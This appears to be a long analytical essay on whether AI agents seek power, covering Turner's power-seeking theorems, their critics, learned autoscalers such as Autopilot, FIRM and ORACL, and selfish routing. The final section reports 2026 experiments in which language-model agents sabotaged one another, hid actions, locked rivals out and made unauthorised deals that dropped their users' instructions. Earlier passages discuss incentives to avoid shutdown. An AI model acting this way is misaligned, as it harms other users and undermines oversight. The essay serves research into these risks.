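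In this calculation, the agent goes right because its favourite outcome is usually there. Nothing makes it value having a choice, and once it has reached that outcome it has no use for the other two.

Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rewards are independent. They take any goal and list every version of it made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Left is the better choice in the 6 where A receives the highest reward, and right is better in the other 18. In the paper, a statement holds for "most" goals if, in every such list, at least as many versions satisfy it as violate it.

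The proof pairs each of the 6 versions that favour left with a different version that favours right. A has the highest reward in those 6 versions, so swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best outcome. At least as many versions therefore favour right as favour left. The 12 versions in which C or D is best also favour right and belong to no pair, so 18 versions favour right and 6 favour left.

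This method works when one branch contains a copy of the other, with different states in the same arrangement. It gives the direction of the tendency but not its size. The three in four comes from counting the outcomes in this example, and with 99 outcomes on the right it would be 99 in 100. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps produces a stronger tendency than one with a single swap.

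### What the power-seeking theorems cover

One of the paper's results holds at every discount factor. If one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and more, then for most goals the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, subject to some conditions on how the branches connect. Exact copies are rare, however. Another result requires less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the states the agent keeps visiting in the long run, so temporary rewards make no difference. For most goals, the agent's optimal policies end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes.

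Shutdown is the best-known application. A running agent may be able to reach many states, but once switched off it stays in one forever. The paper gives an example from the video game Pac-Man in which moving left would get the player killed. Moving left leads to the "game over" screen, a single permanent state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most possible reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

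The theorem covers only where agents end up. A robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay for ever at a particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may well pass through it. In some environments, a detour to a state with more POWER wastes time for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so a state can have high POWER because it is extremely useful for a few goals, even though other states would be better for most.

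Training also usually produces policies that are far from optimal. Turner and colleagues note that even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but did not prove it.

Later work, described in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), relaxes the assumption of optimality. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar tendencies for a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. Their result still describes tendencies across many goals rather than the behaviour of any one agent. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered agents that learn some goal compatible with their training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that this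 result is mathematical rather than experimental, and that it assumes training does give the agent such a goal.

That limitation matters a great deal for service-level objectives, because the goal is known. In the example with four outcomes, an agent that values only A goes left every time, regardless of what agents with the other 18 versions of the goal would do. For a response-time target, the reassigned versions would include goals that reward slow responses or failed requests, which have no bearing on an agent instructed to be fast. Designers choose goals for a reason, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others to be used in practice. For a known target, calculating the value of extra capacity directly is better, as with the queue. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are more useful here, because they apply to a single given goal whenever their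 conditions hold.

The theorems also do not prove that agents will displace others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. In their model, an agent can gain options without anybody losing any. Proving displacement requires a further premise, such as a fixed stock of machines that other people are already using.

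Philosophers including Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, have questioned how much the thesis supports predictions of catastrophe.

### Extra options and their costs

Behind these arguments is the earlier point that free extra options cannot lower the best score an agent can attain, because the best of the old ones is still available. Let O be the set of options an agent has, let O⁺ be a larger set that contains all of O, and let u(o) be the expected utility of option o. Then

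max of u(o) over O⁺ ≥ max of u(o) over O

Tarsney's framework applies the same comparison to whole decision trees, where the value of a situation is the expected utility of the best strategy available from it. The inequality holds for any goal, without assuming a distribution over goals or symmetry between outcomes.

The inequality is also weak, meaning that a new option may leave the best attainable score unchanged. If an agent's options are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, a new option worth 0.9 raises the best attainable score to 0.9, but one worth 0.4 leaves it at 0.7. An agent that values only outcome A gains nothing from access to B, C and D.

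The inequality leaves out what the agent gives up to get the new options. If that loss is c, acquisition is worthwhile only when the best score over O⁺, minus c, is higher than the best score over O. On the shared server with an uncertain load, raising capacity from 102 to 105 requests a second increased the chance of meeting the target from 50% to 84%. If meeting the target is worth 1 point, the extra capacity is worth 0.34 points. An agent does better without it if the effort or risk of obtaining it is equivalent to losing 0.4 points.

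Acquisition can also remove options the agent already had. Suppose an administrator grants nine out of ten requests for more capacity, but stops granting any once the agent has taken cores without permission. The agent has then swapped one option for another, so the inequality no longer applies and the agent's score may go up or down.

An extra option can leave an agent worse off if other people react to it before the agent does anything. Bostrom makes a related observation about information. In standard models, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, but those models assume, among other things, that other agents cannot see into the decision-maker. The claim that extra options never hurt depends on the same assumption. If team B learns that team A's agent can stop team B's programs, it may ask the administrator to remove the agent from the cluster, even if the agent would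 never have used that ability.

Real agents also misjudge the value of their options. Suppose an agent has an option worth 0.7 and gains another worth 0.4, which it estimates at 0.8. The best attainable score is still 0.7, but the agent picks the new option and gets 0.4. Searching through more options also takes time, which counts directly against a target measured in milliseconds.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, whether extra resources have instrumental value therefore depends on the system and its constraints. On a shared machine where operators reserve memory for rare peaks in demand, an agent could use the idle memory with almost no downside to itself until the owner's next peak, provided that nothing blocks access and nobody monitors it.

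## How far the theory predicts what a particular agent will do

An agent could benefit from a neighbour's idle memory and still not take it, or take a little without harming anybody. Discussions of instrumental convergence often skip over these differences. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, asserts that convergent goals "appear in advanced systems regardless of final objectives" and cites Bostrom's thesis in support. Thorstad separates three claims:

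1. Certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Bostrom claims that resources are useful and infers that agents will pursue them. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorems show that agents will pursue resources to a catastrophic degree.

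An agent on a shared server can do harm long before it controls humanity. Displacing 4% of a neighbour's traffic is already too much. Thorstad points out that very few people seek control over humanity, partly because most find the idea unappealing. This is weaker evidence that agents won't displace their neighbours' traffic, since many people with no wish to rule the world still take more than their share of a common resource.

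### From useful to worth pursuing

Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the money is not worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail. Similarly, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

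Some defenders of the thesis answer that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is already assuming something about its desires. This is a good objection when the goal is unknown. But if the goal is a short response time, much of the drawback is delay, which engineers can measure in milliseconds, and an agent that plans faster does lose less time.

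Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the existing accounts do not support a dangerous form of convergence. On the probability-based account, extra capacity promotes a service-level objective if it raises the chance of meeting it. This account suits such objectives well, but it establishes only that the extra capacity is useful.

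### Biases from randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks whether some choices would be more likely than others if nobody knew anything about a superintelligent agent's desires. The model represents the desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected number. Gallow draws the numbers at random and assumes that every outcome's number has the same average across draws, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the other outcomes' numbers.

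Under these conditions, any two options are equally likely to be the better one, so an agent would be as likely to do better by leaving a neighbour's cores alone as by taking them.

Differences appear with three or more options. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose an option with predictable results, because an option that could lead to many outcomes has an expected value close to the average and is seldom the best. The bias is slight. If one option is sure to lead to one outcome, and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two outcomes of its own, the sure option is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

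Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. In one example, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. If it keeps them, it gets the better of two outcomes instead of a single fixed one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all.

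The remaining bias is towards actions that leave more options later. Suppose an agent can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of four others tomorrow. If the values of all five prizes come from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in five, so the agent waits four times in five.

A bias towards having more choices later is not the same as a bias towards survival or resources. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, five times in six, leads to the same choice again. Other things being equal, the agent is biased towards roulette. Gallow also notes that other decision-makers tend to create more decisions, so an agent might face more choices on a busy cluster than on one it had emptied.

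Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources, and the biases Gallow does find can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that actions leading to more choices have more plans in their favour but also leave more to chance, and that it is difficult to say which effect would be stronger. For example, displacing team B might give team A's agent more options, but the result would depend on how team B responded.

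These results depend heavily on how Gallow models desires. Most real goals assign similar values to similar outcomes, so an agent that likes response times of 250 milliseconds will probably like 251 nearly as much. In Gallow's model, the two values are unrelated. In the same discussion, Gallow accepted that this was the assumption to challenge, but asked which distribution critics would use instead.

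Gallow also assumes that different actions always lead to different outcomes, because the action is part of the outcome. For example, an agent that calculates digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources. The assumption is reasonable when an agent's desires could be anything. However, a target that includes only response times gives equal times the same score, however the agent achieves them.

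### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney is more favourable to the thesis, using a model in which different actions can lead to the same outcomes. A decision tree sets out the agent's choices and the chance events that may follow. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney also assumes a random goal. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order, every assignment is possible, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values are independent. "Wider range" can then have several meanings:

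| Situation X compared with situation Y | Chance that a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | Above 50% |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | 100% |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more, once some outcomes trade places | At least 50% |
| X extends Y's range in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | Above 50% |

Suppose option Y always leads to outcome A, while option X lets the agent choose between A and B. Among agents with random preferences, half prefer B and choose X. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, so they choose between X and Y at random. Overall, 75% of agents choose X. But if X has even a tiny disadvantage, every agent that prefers A chooses Y, and X's share drops to just under half.

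Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, though this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Suppose an agent can choose any one of three outcomes and has a 50% chance of bringing it about, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two. More computing power would raise that chance to 90%. Every agent that is not indifferent between the outcomes prefers the extra power, but some would give up much more for it than others. An agent that values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gains 0.4. If it values the others at 0.9, it gains only 0.04, so a small penalty would deter it.

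Many situations cannot be ranked without knowing more about the agent's goal. Tarsney's proof covers any case with three or more outcomes, and an example with four is enough to show the problem. In situation X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In situation Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It can score 1 in X but only 5/6 in Y. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, and can score 1/3 in X and 1/2 in Y. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose X or Y therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common. On a cluster, an agent that only has to avoid an outage might prefer a small guaranteed reserve, while an agent that scores only by setting a speed record might prefer a chance at a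 large reserve.

The problem is less serious for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other situation is better for any goal. Tarsney expects the thesis to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many competing parties, where nobody can get close to absolute power and seeking it is risky. Most agents in data centres are in such a world, but one with administrator rights over a whole cluster could almost completely control who uses the cluster's cores.

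### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare how many versions of a goal favour each action. Thorstad illustrates the weakness of such counts with an imaginary case in which designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal for most goals.

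Designers could then solve the shutdown problem by adding more sheep, which is hard to believe. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would instead value all of Dreamland's states about equally. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that someone who helps an old lady across the street does not become much more likely to harm her just because there are many ways to do it.

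Turner has also become critical of this kind of reasoning, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) describes both the original paper and its 2022 sequel with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Vastly more functions fit the training examples but fail on new sums than get both right, yet trained networks do learn to add, so training evidently does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

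The essay mainly argues against the claim that language models will develop hidden aims even if nobody trains them to pursue goals. It does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner worries that people will build agents from language models and instruct them to complete large projects, and agreed in a comment under the essay that training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions could be a very bad idea. The essay therefore offers less reassurance about agents trained to finish long tasks.

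Clark defends part of the thesis without counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes it less likely that the agent achieves it. An agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in correction, therefore has an incentive to make human intervention less likely. It might do this by resisting, complying or making itself indispensable. Clark concedes that this incentive doesn't predict what the agent will do, because its size is unknown. An agent running a slow service has a similar incentive to acquire extra capacity, but in that case the queue model gives the size of the incentive.

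### From pursuit to harm

An agent that wants more resources will harm others only if the gain outweighs the weight it gives the harm. According to Thorstad, this could happen because the agent gives the harm too little weight, or because it values its own goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh even a properly weighted harm. Suppose displacing team B should count as a loss of 50 points. An agent that counts it as 5 would do it for a gain of 10, and one that counts it as 50 would still do it for a gain of 200.

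Thorstad doubts that training will produce either flaw on a catastrophic scale. Simple systems do learn unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But Thorstad argues that broader training and greater ability make such mistakes rarer.

As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an extreme harm when the harm was described in the question. The answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a task, when it might have to work out for itself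 that the program it is about to stop matters to someone else.

An agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Power is more competitive when agents want different things and will not defer. On the 16-core cluster, team A's agent could use an idle core without affecting team B's work. Once every core is busy, team A can only gain a core if someone else gives one up.

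### Instrumental goals as features to manage

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that people should manage instrumental goals rather than treat them as failures to eliminate. It uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what an end requires. A house requires bricks and beams, although nothing in a brick aims at being a house. Similarly, an AI system trained to plan far ahead and deployed where resources are scarce may need to acquire resources to achieve its objective, even though no designer specified this. Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when training, user requests and infrastructure interact in ways nobody anticipated.

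Fourie concludes that developers cannot remove these tendencies as they would a software bug, and should instead shape objectives, constraints and environments so that systems behave acceptably. One example is shortening the period over which a system plans.

This is convincing about usefulness, since extra capacity will help a slow service as long as its server is nearly full. But "necessary" is too strong a word for most ways of getting that capacity. A fast service needs enough processing power, which doesn't have to come from team B. People can also manage the general tendency while making particular actions impossible, and Fourie recommends limiting the available actions where needed. Shorter planning periods would do less to prevent displacement, because displacement can benefit the agent almost at once.

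### When the objective is known

The operator of an agent with a service-level objective knows the target, and can ask directly whether displacing a neighbour would serve it.

The agent needed capacity for only 2 more requests a second on a server that handles 100, and it could get this by making the server process requests 2% faster. If that is easier for the agent than interfering with the neighbour, the target gives it no reason to displace anyone, even if most other goals would. But if displacing the neighbour is the only way to meet the target and nothing counts against doing so, the agent has a reason to displace it, even though Gallow's random agents would be evenly divided.

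An operator who knows the agent's target can also rank situations without assuming anything about how common different goals are. If the target is to answer 95% of requests within 300 milliseconds, the operator can compare two situations by the agent's chance of meeting it.

The theory best predicts the behaviour of a planner whose programmers wrote the target into its code. In reinforcement learning, the target determines the reward during training, but the agent may learn to pursue something else. In his essay, Turner describes reward as a tool for controlling how strongly training updates the network, and warns that calling it "reward" encourages people to assume that the system will want it.

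### When the learned goal or the next task is unknown

An agent that kept responses fast throughout its training may have learned to care about fast responses, but it may instead have learned to avoid alerts, please its operators, or gather cores as the other agent gathered keys. More computing power would serve most of these goals, so under the thesis developers have reason to be cautious before they know which goal the agent has. An agent that had learned to stay within its allowance would be an exception.

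The set of goals an agent could have learned is far smaller than the set of all possible goals, because each goal has to fit the agent's training, as in Krakovna and Kramár's work on learned goals. Developers could narrow it further by checking the training tasks for cases where extra resources raised the score.

The possible goals lead to different behaviour on a quiet server, where removing the neighbour would barely improve response times. An agent that cared only about staying under 300 milliseconds would gain nothing by removing it, but one that had learned to gather cores might take the neighbour's anyway. A calculation based on the official target would not predict this.

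The thesis also helps predict an agent's behaviour when its goal is known but its next task is not. Suppose an agent's goal is to complete both today's task and tomorrow's, and tomorrow's will be one of ten equally likely tasks. It could complete four of the ten with its present memory and nine with twice as much, so doubling its memory would raise its chance of success tomorrow from 40% to 90%, even if the extra memory is no use today. Averaging over tasks makes more sense here than averaging over goals does in the theorems, because the operator can estimate how often each task comes up.

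An agent that expects to get memory when it needs it has much less reason to hoard. If an administrator grants nine out of ten requests, the agent's chance of success without a reserve is 40% + 0.9 × 50% = 85%. Taking the memory in advance would add only 5 percentage points.

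## Automated controllers that already work to service-level objectives

Companies already use autoscalers, programs that adjust how much computing power a service gets as demand changes. An autoscaler can change how many copies of a program run at once (horizontal scaling) or how much processing power or memory each copy may use (vertical scaling). Like the agent on the shared server, autoscalers act repeatedly on a measurement, usually without a person approving each step, and more capacity often improves the measurements they target.

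### From measurement to action

For *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) built a controller to the same specification as the default Kubernetes autoscaler, which follows a fixed rule. Every 15 seconds, the controller measures how busy the copies of a service are and compares the average with a target, which they set at 50%. If four copies are 80% busy, the same work would keep 4 × 80 / 50 = 6.4 copies 50% busy, so the controller increases the number to seven. It ignores deviations of less than 10%. It adds copies at once but waits for 300 seconds of lower demand before removing any, and it always keeps between one and ten.

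The wait prevents oscillation. When Khilji and colleagues delayed the measurements by 10 seconds, the controller that waited stayed close to its target. A simpler controller that did not wait kept swinging between the minimum and maximum number of copies allowed, and the service was repeatedly overloaded about threefold.

With this rule, an engineer chooses a target for processor use and hopes that fast responses follow, because the rule does not use response times. *SLO-Scaler* (2026) points out that the standard autoscaler takes 30 to 90 seconds to react, long enough for a burst of traffic to break a service-level objective. The autoscaler also treats each service separately, although a delay in one can spread to the services that depend on it. Such a controller has little scope for displacement, since it can only change the number of copies of its own service.

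### Google's Autopilot

Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe Autopilot, the main autoscaler on Google's internal cloud. At the time, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of the cloud's resource use. Engineers who set memory limits by hand tend to ask for too much, because the system may kill a program that exceeds its limit. Autopilot's objective is to reduce slack, the gap between the limit and actual use, without making programs run out of memory or processing power.

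A monitoring system records each job's resource use and summarises it every five minutes. Autopilot's machine-learning version tests possible limits against this record. For each limit, it adds up three penalties: one for use above the limit, one for use below it, and a fixed one if the limit would change. It picks the limit with the lowest total and adds a safety margin. Autopilot runs many variants of this calculation side by side and follows the one that would have worked best on the job's past use. The cluster's scheduler then finds room for the new limit and applies it.

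Jobs under this version of Autopilot had an average slack of 23%, against 46% for jobs whose owners set flexible limits by hand. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but unused memory also fell, from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, when 500 jobs switched to Autopilot. Autopilot therefore tends to give memory back, as one would expect from an objective that penalises unused memory.

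Autopilot can still push out other people's work indirectly. If it raises a job's limit and the job's machine is full, the system stops lower-priority tasks to make room. Those tasks move to other machines, where they may push out still lower-priority tasks. Google greatly reduced its number of priority levels, partly to limit these cascades. Because the job stays within its quota and the scheduler decides which tasks to stop, this is a permitted use of resources rather than displacement in the strict sense. The immediate effect on a stopped task's owner is similar, though the system usually reschedules the task within a few tens of seconds.

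Autopilot's objective includes a fixed penalty for changing a limit, partly because a change can force tasks off their machines, including tasks from other jobs. The objective therefore gives some weight to effects on other jobs, but the penalty is the same whether a change displaces no tasks or sets off a chain of displacements.

### FIRM

*FIRM* (Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to manage microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online application. When responses miss their objective, one part of FIRM identifies the programs that are probably responsible. A trained agent then sets each program's limits on processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk access and network bandwidth, within a fixed minimum and maximum for each resource. The researchers trained the agent by creating shortages and letting it learn which limits relieved them.

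The agent's reward is

α × S × 5 + (1 − α) × (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅)

where S is the target response time divided by the current one, each u is the share of a limit that the program actually uses, and α sets the balance between speed and thrift. Suppose α is 0.5, the target is 300 milliseconds, responses take 600, and the program uses 80% of every limit. The reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.25. If higher limits bring responses down to 300 milliseconds and use down to 60%, the reward rises to 4. If the agent raises the limits again, with no further gain in speed, until the program uses only 30% of them, the reward falls back to 3.25. The second term therefore discourages hoarding. Neither term includes the response times of other customers' programs.

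In tests on four sample applications, FIRM had up to 16 times fewer violations of the objective than the Kubernetes autoscaler, while cutting the total processor limit by 29% to 62%. Once trained, it ended a violation in 1.7 seconds on average.

FIRM has no action that stops another user's program. It could give one program a larger share of a machine's memory bandwidth, which might leave less for other programs on that machine. If a program's new limit would exceed the machine's capacity, FIRM starts another copy of the program instead. The researchers assumed that some machine would always have room for it. They also switched off all other users' work on the cluster to keep it from affecting their measurements, so their experiments could not have revealed harm to other users.

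### Learned controllers in 2026

Researchers are still applying reinforcement learning to the problem. *VERA* (2026), for example, uses it to adjust memory for high-performance computing. But Khilji and colleagues report that, after more than a decade of research, operators do not use reinforcement learning at scale to run live services. They describe Autopilot as a set of hand-built rules with some machine learning added.

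In some recent designs, the learned component controls machines only indirectly. The controller in *Learning to Remember* (2026) adjusts the processor target of the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which then chooses the number of copies. It also adjusts limits on how many requests the service accepts. Kubernetes' own safeguards therefore still apply. The controller's reward combines service quality with the state of the infrastructure, to prevent what the paper calls the "degenerate provisioning behavior" common with standard rewards. The controller has no direct way to displace other workloads, but if its reward counted only the speed of accepted requests, it could score well by turning away most of its users.

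*ORACL* (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the controller. The system describes the cluster to the model in words, with measurements sorted into bands such as low, medium and high, because language models can be poor at judging small numerical differences. The model lists possible faults, predicts whether a change in resources would help, and names a cause. A separate program extracts the changes that the model predicts will help, uses simple rules to reject obviously unsafe ones, and carries out the rest.

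In a test on a sample shop application, all the learned systems had one day of training data. After a warm-up period, the average response time was 162 milliseconds with ORACL, 206 with FIRM and 269 with a threshold-based Kubernetes autoscaler. With full training on a larger application, FIRM did slightly better than ORACL.

ORACL can change only the number of copies, processing power and memory. A language model asked how to speed up a slow server might well suggest stopping a neighbour's program, but ORACL could not carry out that suggestion. It could displace others at most indirectly, by taking extra capacity that they might have needed.

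### Waste and interference

The most common side effect in these systems is that they keep more resources than they need. Bai and colleagues ran several copies of their language model on the larger application, each responsible for a different part. When two copies disagreed, the system chose whichever decision provided more resources. Autopilot's horizontal scaling adds copies of a job immediately but delays removing them. For about three-quarters of the jobs using it, the delay is two or three days. Both policies are cautious engineering and affect other users only on a crowded cluster. Those users may then have to wait for capacity that sits idle.

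Another side effect is constant reshuffling. Khilji and colleagues re-examined an influential learned autoscaler from 2019, whose objective gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting the service agreement, 0.09 to the resources used and 0.01 to the number of changes. Even in normal conditions it made about 1,500 changes in each test period, while a simple threshold controller made 56. The designers had included the number of changes in the objective, but with so little weight that it barely affected the score.

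Controllers also interfere with one another. Qiu, Mao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning controllers on serverless platforms, where a cloud provider runs customers' short programs on demand. They found that the delay exceeded by only the slowest 1% of calls was up to 4.8 times worse on a platform with many customers than when the controller ran in isolation. This is plausible even if every controller works as designed, because a controller that learned how a machine responds to its own actions will make mistakes when several others are changing the same machine.

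### Selfish routing

Agents can make one another worse off without any of them making a mistake. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits the economist Arthur Pigou with probably the first account of this, in 1920. In one example, two roads lead to the same town. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so half an hour if half of them do and a full hour if all do.

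The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it, and the average journey is one hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. This is the best split, because the average is (1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x², which is lowest at x = ½. At that split, one more driver who switches to the second road saves half an hour but adds half an hour in total to everyone else's journeys. Each driver who switches after that adds more time to the others' journeys than they save, but has no reason to take that into account.

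For a road network, the price of anarchy is the average travel time when all drivers choose their routes selfishly, divided by the lowest possible average. In Pigou's example it is 1 / ¾ = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network where the time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, ax + b with a and b at least zero. The proof also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

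A busy server's response time does not rise linearly with load. Suppose programs generate 90 requests a second and can send each one either to a shared server that handles 100 a second or to private machines that always take 100 milliseconds. In the M/M/1 model, the shared server's average response time is 1 / (100 − x) seconds when it receives x requests a second, so it is faster than the private machines until it receives 90. If every program picks the faster option, all 90 requests go to the shared server and take 100 milliseconds on average. Sending about 68 there and the rest to the private machines would reduce the overall average to 48 milliseconds. The ratio of these averages, called the price of anarchy, is about 2.1, well above the maximum of 4/3 for linear response times.

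The ratio can be far higher with other cost functions. If the second road in Pigou's example took x¹⁰ hours instead of x, the ratio would be about 3.5, and *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains that higher powers raise it without limit. But real traffic can be much less wasteful than these worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate that the ratio for Singapore's roads is below 1.22.

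Extra options can also hurt when everyone gets them. In Dietrich Braess's 1968 example, two routes each combine a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, with one that always takes an hour. Drivers split evenly and take an hour and a half. If someone builds an instant link between the routes, every driver uses both of the x-hour roads and the journey takes two hours. The rule that free options never hurt fails here because other drivers also respond to the new link.

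The loss arises because each decision leaves out other people's delays, which is the first of the four conditions for displacement. It occurs even though none of these drivers blocks a road and no program on the shared server exceeds its allowance.

### Why a lack of reported sabotage is weak evidence

None of the papers on these controllers reports one that disabled a competing program. But a controller with no action for stopping other programs will never stop one, even if its objective would favour doing so. Its clean record is therefore no evidence of what the same objective would lead to if more actions were available.

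The controllers' actions are narrow by design. Khilji and colleagues describe each one as a call to the cluster's management system, with conditions and immediate effects that engineers fixed in advance. Their experiments were poorly suited to finding harm to neighbours because they did not test interference between customers who share machines, which they note current benchmarks also omit. Operators seldom use reinforcement learning for this work, so there is little experience from live services to make up for the missing tests.

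Autopilot is somewhat better evidence, because it has run on a very large scale and its decisions can push out other jobs' tasks. It did not exploit this, but its design made that unlikely, since it sets limits from a job's own past use and its objective does not improve when another job's task stops.

Unlike an autoscaler, an agent with general access to a machine can run any command its account permits, which on a loosely configured machine may include stopping other people's programs. Google's AI Operator, which investigates alerts and selects remedies, is closer to this kind of agent than an autoscaler is, but a human engineer must approve its critical operations. The record of autoscalers provides very little evidence of what such an agent would do without that approval.

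## Experiments in which AI agents share a system or a market

Language-model agents often have the broad access that autoscalers lack. In 2026, researchers had several agents share a machine, budget or market and recorded how they treated one another. Some of these experiments made conflict unavoidable, while others only made resources scarce, so they are not equally good evidence about resource acquisition.

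### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers experiments with Claude, the company's family of language models. In one, three copies of the same model each had to move a Python program to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

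With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was impeding their work on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They stopped each other's programs, left software running to stop those programs again if they restarted, and cut off each other's access to the machine. They also hid some of their actions. One copy of a model called Mythos Preview reasoned that shutting the others out might harm real colleagues, but that the alternative might be an endless conflict that left the service unusable.

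Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 usually settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%).

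That 98% includes runs in which one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. According to Anthropic, models of the Mythos class often succeeded in locking the others out before they resolved the conflict productively. The lockout is more relevant to displacement than the truce, because it stops the other two users' work while it lasts. Bostrom's point that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what serves its goals could apply to both the lockout and the truce. A capable agent may find it easier to take over a machine and to work out that its rivals have conflicting instructions and are not attacking it.

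In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losers then conceded and dropped their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that the agents made a deal nobody had authorised them to make, and that two of the three users lost what they had asked for as a result.

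Anthropic deliberately made the three tasks incompatible. No agent could finish without undoing the others' work, so extra machines would not have helped. On the shared server, by contrast, the agent could meet its target with 2% more capacity and leave its neighbour alone. Anthropic's experiment therefore tests conflict over goals more than scarcity. Its agents also had enough control over their shared machine to remove one another's access, which a careful operator would normally not allow.

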